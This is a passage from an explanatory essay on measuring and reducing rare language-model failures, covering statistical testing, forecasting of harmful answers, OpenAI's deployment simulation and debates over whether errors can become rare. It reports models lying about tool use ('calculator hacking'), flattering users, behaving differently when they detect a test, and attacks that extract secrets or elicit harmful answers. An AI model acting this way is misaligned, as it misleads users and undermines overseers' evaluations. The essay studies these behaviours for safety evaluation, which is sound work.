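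His reason is that ordinary things combine in unusual ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, then drive on. But if a construction worker holds the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination.

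*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, estimates the number of such combinations. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. (Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion.) If 30% of all problems were of this kind, according to the essay, millions of hours spent fixing them one by one would not noticeably reduce their number.

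One reader replied that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. A car that is safe on 99% of trips, the reader argued, is more likely to fail in ways like mistaking a woman walking a bicycle for one riding it. In the repair model, the reader's point is that nearly all of the billion pᵢ could be practically zero. Counting combinations shows that the list is long, but the essay's argument also depends on the 30% figure, which it assumes.

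Koopman adds that retraining may not fix even a known problem. He cites a news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and he suspects that systems trained as a single piece are hard to correct in this way. He also thinks the companies no longer rely on training alone, since they employ remote assistants to decide what a car should do when it is uncertain. This catches rare problems that nobody listed in advance, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

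### How language-model failures are distributed

The exponent a for language-model failures is unknown, and their frequencies may not follow a power law. Several findings provide indirect evidence.

The measured learning curves of large neural networks suggest a heavy tail. According to Hutter, their errors fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 1/2 and typically far below it. In his model, this requires a to be less than 2. A learning-curve exponent of 0.1, for instance, corresponds to an a of about 1.1. But these curves describe errors on test data as training data grow, not the failures left in a finished chatbot after targeted repairs. Hutter doesn't know whether his formula holds outside his own model.

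Many of the failures ProbeLLM found belonged to no cluster, as we would expect if there were many rare, separate failure modes. They could also be unclustered because there were too few tests, or because the clustering program missed common causes. The levelling-off in the twenty-round experiment is equally ambiguous.

The experiments on generalization are more encouraging. Training GPT-4o to count r's also worked for words it had not been trained on, so many failures that look separate can be a single failure mode. The automated researchers' fixes also carried over to new tests, but that study covered only alignment failures common enough to measure.

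To measure a directly, a developer would need a large random sample of real conversations, a judge who does not rely on users' complaints, and a way to group the failures by cause. The grouping affects the result because treating every miscounted word as a separate mode makes the tail look much longer than treating letter counting as a single mode.

Even then, the sample would cover only the more common failures. A failure mode that affects one query in a million has a 5% chance of appearing at all in 50,000 conversations. Statistical methods can estimate the combined frequency of these unseen modes, but how quickly further repairs would reduce it depends on the frequency of each mode. Adams's table shows that a slope measured on common faults need not continue among rare ones.

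## Measuring the errors that remain

A chatbot that fails on one query in a million and answers a billion queries a day fails 1,000 times a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the use of language models at billions of queries a day, so failures this rare matter. A developer can't tell from complaints whether the failure rate is that low, because users report some kinds of error far more often than others. The developer has to sample queries from ordinary use and judge the answer to each one.

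### The rule of three

Suppose the developer draws n queries at random and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and p is small, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is about e^(−np). This chance equals 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. So after n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. To show at this confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

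A model that only just meets the standard will probably not pass. A model with a true failure rate of one in 2 million has a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. A 95% chance requires a true rate of about one in 58 million. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

Someone also has to judge the answers. At ten cents a test, roughly what ProbeLLM cost, 3 million trials cost $300,000. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in those trials, and people would have to check them. A judge that misses a fifth of the failures raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 3.75/n.

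Small tests often can't show whether a fix worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. The original and fine-tuned models each typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. The rule of three then puts both failure rates below 0.15%, which leaves open whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that the fine-tuning had helped.

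### Fixed test sets and new versions

Many developers keep a fixed list of test questions and rerun it on every version. If the list has 10,000 questions and the developer runs it 300 times, the model gives 3 million answers, but the rule of three bounds the error rate only on those 10,000 questions. If one query in 100,000 triggers a certain failure mode, even a randomly drawn list of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case rerunning the list won't reveal the failure mode.

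Test lists are rarely random and often contain old failures that developers have already trained the model on. Messages in one long conversation also resemble each other, so 3 million messages from 300,000 conversations provide less information than 3 million independent messages.

Trials without failures are evidence only about the version tested, so they don't establish the failure rate after an update. The new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of inputs that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. To show that this share is below one in a million, the developer has to compare the two versions on 3 million queries and find no regressions, which is as much work as testing the new version from the beginning.

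A fix with a limited reach needs much less retesting. Suppose the software retrieves a stored correction for only one query in 1,000 and leaves the weights alone. The other 999 queries get the same treatment as before. If the developer tests 3,000 of the affected queries and finds no regression, the regression rate among them is below one in 1,000, and over all queries it is below

0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million.

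Fine-tuning offers no such shortcut, since it can change the answer to any query.

### Software for aircraft and reactors

Engineers ran into these limits long before chatbots existed. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once.

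They also asked whether a record of past repairs could replace some of the testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extend it to predict later rates. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The growth curve can predict a very low failure rate, but confirming the prediction would take as much testing as before.

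Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate reason for the earlier paper was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate this level of reliability.

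A chatbot is easier to test than a flight controller, because the developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real time to pass. A large company can afford 3 million trials. But to show that a chatbot fails at most once in a billion queries, which would still allow one failure a day at a billion queries a day, the developer needs 3 billion trials without a failure. At ten cents each, they would cost $300 million, and the developer would have to repeat them after an update.

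### Failure modes seen only once

The rule of three applies when the developer has found no failures. When a sample does contain failures, the developer can use them to estimate how common the unseen failure modes are. The method is the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

combined rate of unseen modes ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (queries in the sample).

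Suppose that 40 failure modes each occur exactly once in a million random queries. The unseen modes then have a combined rate of about 40/1,000,000 = 0.00004 per query.

If we pick one of the million queries at random, the chance that it triggered a failure mode that no other query triggered is 40 in a million, because 40 modes were seen exactly once. The next user query is in almost the same position, with a million other queries to compare it with instead of 999,999, so its chance of triggering a new mode is about the same.

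The formula agrees with the model of repair in the previous section, where a chatbot with ever rarer failure modes had a residual error rate of 0.031% after 50,000 queries. On average, about 15 of its modes would have occurred exactly once by then, so the formula gives 15/50,000, or 0.03%. A developer of a real chatbot doesn't know the probabilities of its failure modes but can count the modes seen exactly once. If the developer then fixes every mode in the sample without causing side effects, the Good-Turing figure estimates the residual error rate.

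At a billion queries a day, a rate of 0.00004 means 40,000 daily failures of kinds the developer has never seen. The estimate is rough because chance can easily shift a count of 40 by a dozen. It also depends on how the developer groups the failures. If ten of the 40 are really one mode seen ten times, the estimate drops to 0.00003. As with the rule of three, the sample has to be random and the judge has to catch the failures.

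### Forecasting from near misses

Both methods described so far record only whether an answer failed, not how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used that closeness to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 gets a harmless answer in almost every test, but many such queries together are dangerous. If 100,000 queries, each asked once, have an elicitation probability of 0.00001 each, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

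The forecast concerns the worst queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, describes how the maximum of a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They assumed that, among the highest scores, the score that one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

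In the following example, with invented numbers, that factor is 0.75. The last column gives the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds.

| Queries (n) | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably find no failures. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

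To test their forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from token probabilities without generating text. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

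Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

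In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

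Schwarzer and Niekum set out two assumptions that the forecast depends on. The scores must continue along the straight line beyond the range of the test, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. They built an artificial example in which the second assumption usually fails. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, and the line fitted to the other prompts doesn't show how well the attacks work.

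In the study by Jones and colleagues, a language model wrote all the queries about a substance from similar instructions, so a small sample probably resembled the rest. Real prompts vary more. The WildChat result covers one kind of failure on one selected set of prompts, so it doesn't show that forecasts are usually too low. But it is a reason not to rely on them when users may do something the test didn't include.

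Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third and barely changed the model. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

### Making a rare failure common

To measure a very small elicitation probability directly, a developer needs many answers to the same query. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public test and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, but it complied with 74.0% of the requests at least once in 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Testers who sample one answer per request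 would miss most of these failures.

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer answers. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives the answer x with probability p(x) and the copy gives it with probability q(x), each harmful answer gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate from k answers is

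(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

For example, suppose only one answer to a query is harmful, and the original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.2. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

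Angell and colleagues made the copy by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's intermediate results. They calculated the list from the difference between safe and unsafe examples and adjusted the strength of the change to keep the copy close to the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 0.0001, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples, but this check is rough for probabilities that small, because an answer with a probability of 0.0001 appears on average only once in that many samples.

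The copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind the copy almost never gives, 500 samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be half the true value with nothing to indicate the error. Even innocent rewordings of a request changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

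Reichherzer and colleagues use the change made by fine-tuning to amplify the failures it suppressed. For each possible next token, their method, ALE, subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-probability from the earlier model's to get a difference d, then adds α · d to the earlier model's log-probability. Setting α to −1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the earlier model, and larger values move further from the safe behaviour. In the example with secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 answers failed when α was 4.5. The software calculates how quickly the probabilities of those failing answers change with α and uses this slope to estimate the failure rate at 0 and −1.

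In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. The method estimated failure probabilities as low as about 0.00001 from around 1,000 judged answers. It can therefore show whether a fix made a known failure rarer, even when the model passes an ordinary test both before and after the fix. The extrapolation works only if the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing linearly, which was approximately true in these cases but may not be in others.

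### Where the inputs come from

Because answers are partly random, the formula for the residual error rate needs a small change. Instead of marking each input as failed or not, we use its elicitation probability p(x):

residual error rate = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Importance sampling and ALE estimate the elicitation probability, p(x), for prompts that someone has chosen. A prompt that has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and makes up one query in a million adds only 0.0000000001 to the residual error rate. To estimate the total rate, a developer also needs D(x), the probability that a user will send the prompt.

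Some researchers avoid this problem by defining an artificial D(x). In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for models with one to four layers, which are far smaller than any chatbot. They note that searches for failing inputs often find none and so produce an estimate of zero. Their method uses the model's intermediate numbers instead. The best method depended on how errors were penalized, and one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

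*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, a framework that needs only the model's answers. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens and looks for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose it keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, generates variants whose answers pass the same length cutoff, and again keeps the top 10%. If 30% of the next set produce answers over the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. This allows a fair comparison between models, but real users don't type such prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

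OpenAI takes the inputs from real conversations instead. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, a post of June 2026, the company announced that it had begun to use this method, *deployment simulation*, before releasing models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Draw random conversations that users had with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
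2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another model judge the answers, both for known failures and for new kinds.
4. Use the share of failures as a forecast, and compare it with the real rate after release.

The following table compares the methods by the inputs they use.

| Method | Source of the inputs | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A sample that resembles future use | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | The worst of a much larger number of queries |
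| Angell and colleagues | Chosen prompts | The model's weights | Failure probability for each prompt |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Chosen prompts | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Failure rate before and after a fix |
| Parulekar and Liu | A distribution set by the researchers | The model's intermediate numbers | Probability of one particular output token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial strings of tokens | Answers only | Share of those strings with extreme answers |
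| Williams and colleagues | Earlier conversations | Answers, and reasoning for some failures | Failure rates in the next release |

### Replaying conversations at OpenAI

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including disallowed sexual content and lying to the user about using tools. When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, was right 54% of the time. The usual test therefore did about as well as chance, which supports the earlier point about fixed test lists.

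The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main difference.

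For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simpler forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds. The simulation did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked which conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of those from ordinary test collections. It labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the forecast.

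The sample still leaves out much of what people do with the models. It excluded business customers, programmers who reach the model through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Use also changes over time. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may partly explain this. So even a precise estimate may be out of date a few weeks later.

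Deployment simulation, like any direct sample, can easily miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that look risky and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the developer tests 300,000 of them without a failure. The failure rate in this group is then below one in 100,000, so the group adds less than one in 10 million to the overall rate. But 300,000 tests without a failure on the other 99% only show that those conversations add less than about one in 100,000. The developer can claim a lower overall rate only with some other reason to believe that failures are rare outside the risky group. Old conversations are also of little use for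 predicting failures that a new ability makes possible, because nobody could have used that ability at the time.

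## Arguments over whether the remaining errors can be made rare enough

Testing can show how often one version of a model fails, but not whether years of further repair would make failures rare. People argue about that using mathematics, comparisons with other technologies and the record of past models.

### The whack-a-mole objection

Ernest Davis's poem *Whack-A-Mole* describes how the AI researcher Yejin Choi questioned GPT about laundry. In April 2023 she said that five wet shirts had dried in the sun in five hours, and asked how long thirty would have taken. GPT answered thirty hours, although the shirts could all dry at once. In June it got this question right, but when she said that five garments took ten hours to dry and asked how long twenty would take, it answered forty hours. Two months later it got that question right too, but failed a third version. Davis complains that a model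 that fails a task can often do it soon afterwards, "but only that specific task".

The objection has two premises: people can ask far more questions than anyone can check, and a fix works only for questions similar to the one that prompted it. If both are true, most failures will remain after any number of fixes.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, support the first premise with Google's figure that 15% of each day's searches have never been made before. Reviewers can't have checked those in advance. A tester who searched YouTube only for "climate change" would have found scientific videos and missed the many unscientific ones that came up for "climate manipulation". For the second premise, they cite machine translation. After press coverage in 2018, developers corrected the handling of Turkish pronouns, which don't indicate gender.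 In 2021 the same problem turned up with Hungarian. The paper presents this as an old problem coming back, but the first fix may never have covered Hungarian.

The "impossible" in their title refers to their mathematical results about protecting the privacy of people whose text a model learns from and about resisting planted false data. These results set no limit on what repair can achieve.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often writes with Davis, argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. If so, fixing one failure might not fix others. He cites a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which the car's software had probably not learned to recognise in that position. A person doesn't need such an example, because a general rule against driving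 into big things covers it.

In experiments, some fixes spread further than others. GPT-4o's training on r's, for instance, carried over to new words but hardly to a's. The second premise is therefore true of only some fixes, and we can't determine from three questions about laundry whether those are more common than the rest.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't imply a high error rate. Suppose 15% of a chatbot's queries are new and it fails on 1% of those. New queries then add 0.15 percentage points to the residual error rate, however many other questions people could have asked.

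### Open and bounded domains

In *The Architecture of Errors*, a preprint released before peer review, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) express the same worry mathematically. They distinguish an open domain, where users can bring any task, from a bounded one, such as answering medical questions from a fixed library.

Their first proposition is about open domains. Suppose that a domain contains an endless sequence of failures, and that any finite list of fixes that covers all the earlier failures misses the next one. Then no finite list can bring the error rate below a chosen limit for every failure mode. A finite list that covered them all would cover the first thousand failures, so by assumption it would miss the next one.

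The conclusion is almost the same as the assumption, and Arbuzov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that every open domain contains such a sequence. They also point out that the result concerns the worst failure mode rather than the average query, so the modes a list misses may have a tiny total probability. For example, the second chatbot in the earlier model of repair had infinitely many failure modes, yet its error rate kept falling towards zero.

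They also estimate what it costs to discover new failure modes. They assume that after observing T failures, a developer has found at most

q = A + σ ln T

different modes, where A and σ depend on the domain. Finding q modes therefore takes at least e^((q − A)/σ) failures. With σ at 1.85, five more modes require

e^(5/1.85) ≈ 15

times as many observed failures, and ten more require about 220 times as many. These multiples are accurate only if developers discover modes about as fast as the formula allows.

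Logarithmic growth is an assumption, and there is little evidence for it. The value of σ comes from a survey that sorted roughly 10,000 failures into 17 categories, which gives σ = 17/ln 10,000 ≈ 1.85. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody has published a curve showing how the number of categories grows as failures accumulate. They also consider it possible that the number of categories grows as a power of the number of failures. With an exponent of 0.3, going from 17 categories to 22 would take only (22/17)^(1/0.3) ≈ 2.4 times as many failures.

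The survey categories may also be too broad to count as failure modes. In another of their sources, two types of error account for 86% of models' failures on a set of programming tasks. The more common type, AssertionError, typically means that a program ran but gave the wrong result. That can happen for many reasons, so no single fix would remove all of these errors.

The second proposition is more encouraging. In a bounded domain, the kinds of input, the users, the sources of information and the standard for a good answer all stay the same for a time. Reviewing contracts under one country's law is such a domain, and reviewing contracts from several countries is a different one. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a bounded domain has a limited number of failure modes, C, and that a developer fixes the most common ones first. To reduce the error rate on difficult decisions from e to ε, the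 developer then needs about

m = C^(1 − ε/e)

fixes, rounded up. With 17 failure modes, halving the error rate takes 5 fixes, cutting it to a tenth takes 13, and cutting it to a hundredth takes all 17. As with Adams's IBM faults, very low error rates require nearly the whole list, even though the formula assumes that each fix works perfectly and has no side effects. A long answer may also contain many difficult decisions, and an error in any of them can spoil it.

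The most convincing examples in the paper are fixes that remove a whole class of errors. *Constrained decoding* gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format, so the model can't produce a malformed answer. In one study, passing calculations to an ordinary program eliminated calculation errors, which had caused 30% of the failures on school mathematics problems. Of the failures that remained, 62% came from faulty reasoning and 36% from misunderstanding the question. Arbuzov and colleagues find at least a partial remedy for 13 of the 17 survey categories. In the other four, such as misinterpreting what the user asked for, the model chooses the wrong thing to do.

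Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, also favours combining neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. He calls this a starting point and "not a panacea", because the successful system he describes works only on the kind of task it was designed for.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors may follow from the statistics of training. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once. The text probably leaves out a similar share of the birthdays people might ask about, by the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate. A model can't work out a missing birthday from other facts, so if it guesses, it will nearly always be wrong.

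Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a result of this kind about *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from the rest of the text, and calibrated models, which roughly means models whose probabilities match actual frequencies. After pretraining, such a model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, or higher, even if that text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

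The result doesn't cover letter counting or arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that the training text repeats often. It also doesn't apply to a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to every other question.

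In practice, models often guess because common tests reward it. Vempala explains in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a wild guess might turn out to be right, while a blank answer is certain to score zero. A test could instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −9 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

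points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 90%.

Abstention has a cost, and OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model made about a third as many errors and gave nearly as many right answers. But it left half the questions unanswered, and 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong. To reduce the errors further, it would have to decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. An IBM product manager points out in the same article that a model which always answers "I don't know" isn't very useful either.

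A model can also look up facts. Arbuzov and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which GPT-5's factual errors on SimpleQA fell from 47% to 9.6% with web access, though they warn that the figures come from different test conditions. A model that searches isn't limited to what it could learn from its training text, but it may still find a wrong page or misread a good one.

### People who search for failures

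Some people try to make a model fail, and they can raise its residual error rate a great deal even if there are few of them. Suppose that a chatbot fails on one ordinary query in a million, that one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that 1% of attacks succeed. The residual error rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011.

Attackers send 0.1% of the queries and cause about 91% of the failures.

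Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a developer can't stop such people by making bad behaviour merely rare. They describe a model's probabilities as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which has a small share α. They also assume that the two components would write noticeably different text. If a prompt contains a sentence that the bad component would have been more likely to write, the odds shift towards that component, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by r, then after n sentences

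odds of bad behaviour = α/(1 − α) · rⁿ.

If α is one in a million and r is 10, six sentences from an attacker make the odds even, and eight make them about 100 to 1. If further training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds. Under these assumptions, every behaviour that training has left possible has some prompt that will bring it out.

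The theorem proves that such prompts exist, but not that anyone can find them. Real models also may not divide so neatly into two components. And the theorem covers only the model, while a developer can also limit the length of prompts, filter answers and block users who keep trying such prompts.

To stop many attacks, a developer only has to make them take more effort than they are worth. Repeated repair can help, as when it doubled the time testers needed to fool Redwood's classifier. Fixing failures quickly also matters, because a failure that was practically unknown can become common within hours once someone publishes a working prompt. Even a narrow fix for that prompt is useful. These measures do less against a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once.

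### Better models or more fixes

Old failures may also disappear because the next model is better at everything. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander put questions that Marcus had used against earlier models to a newer version of GPT-3. He tried a similar new question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. The newer model got four out of six questions right that the original GPT-3 had failed, according to Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*

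Marcus conceded those examples but not that the general problems, such as reasoning about physical objects or other people, had been solved. He also passed on Davis's criticism that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed any that the new version had begun to get wrong. On the full set of questions, Davis found a smaller improvement and some answers that had become worse.

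In February 2025, Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounted that GPT-4 could solve most of the 15 problems Marcus had drawn up for GPT-3. Marcus's *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* cites a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many kinds of reasoning failure, including in models marketed for reasoning. Such a catalogue shows that failures exist, but not how often users encounter them. Todd's history has a different weakness, since developers may have trained later models on questions Marcus had made public.

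A developer could run an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. It would privately collect 200 failure modes, choose 100 at random to fix, and leave the rest alone. It would then train the next model twice, once with the fixes and once without, and test both versions on new questions covering all 200 failure modes. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Version of the next model | Errors on the 100 chosen modes | Errors on the other 100 |
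|---|---|---|
| Without the fixes | 40% | 40% |
| With the fixes | 10% | 35% |

If the old model had failed on all these questions, general training would have removed 60% of the errors. The fixes would have removed another 30 percentage points where the developer applied them and 5 points elsewhere. A random sample of ordinary queries would show whether the fixes had also caused regressions. Training a large model twice is expensive, but a developer could run the experiment on a smaller one first.

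Arbuzov and colleagues expect targeted fixes to be a better use of resources than general training in a bounded domain, because general training would address the same local failures only indirectly, among many other tasks. That advantage shrinks in an open domain, where the developer doesn't know which failures to look for.

General ability may also help with some failures more than others. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one participant argued that a system which generalised well would also cope with rare situations. People can often do a new task with few mistakes once someone has explained it, or at least know when the risk of error is high. The essay's author thought this might well hold in practice, but replied that a system can predict the world accurately without doing what people want. GPT-4o's flattery fits the author's point, because OpenAI's likely explanation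 was a badly chosen reward. A more capable model trained on the same reward might have flattered users more skilfully.

### How rare is rare enough

In 2017, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017), Marcus thought that 80% accuracy might be good enough for recommending products, but not for diagnosing diseases or driving cars. A rough limit for any use is

acceptable error rate = benefit per task / cost per error.

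Suppose a company saves $5 each time a model processes an invoice, and an undetected error costs $500. The model is worth using if it gets fewer than 1% of invoices wrong. If an error costs $50,000, the limit is 0.01%. In a bounded task like this, the company can sample past invoices to estimate the error rate and the cost of an error, and have a person check the largest payments.

The developer of a general chatbot needs separate error-rate limits for different kinds of failure. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for recipes, because a user who gets a poor one loses little and can ask again, but it would be far too high for answers that encourage self-harm. An overall error rate can be low even when the chatbot exceeds the most important limit.

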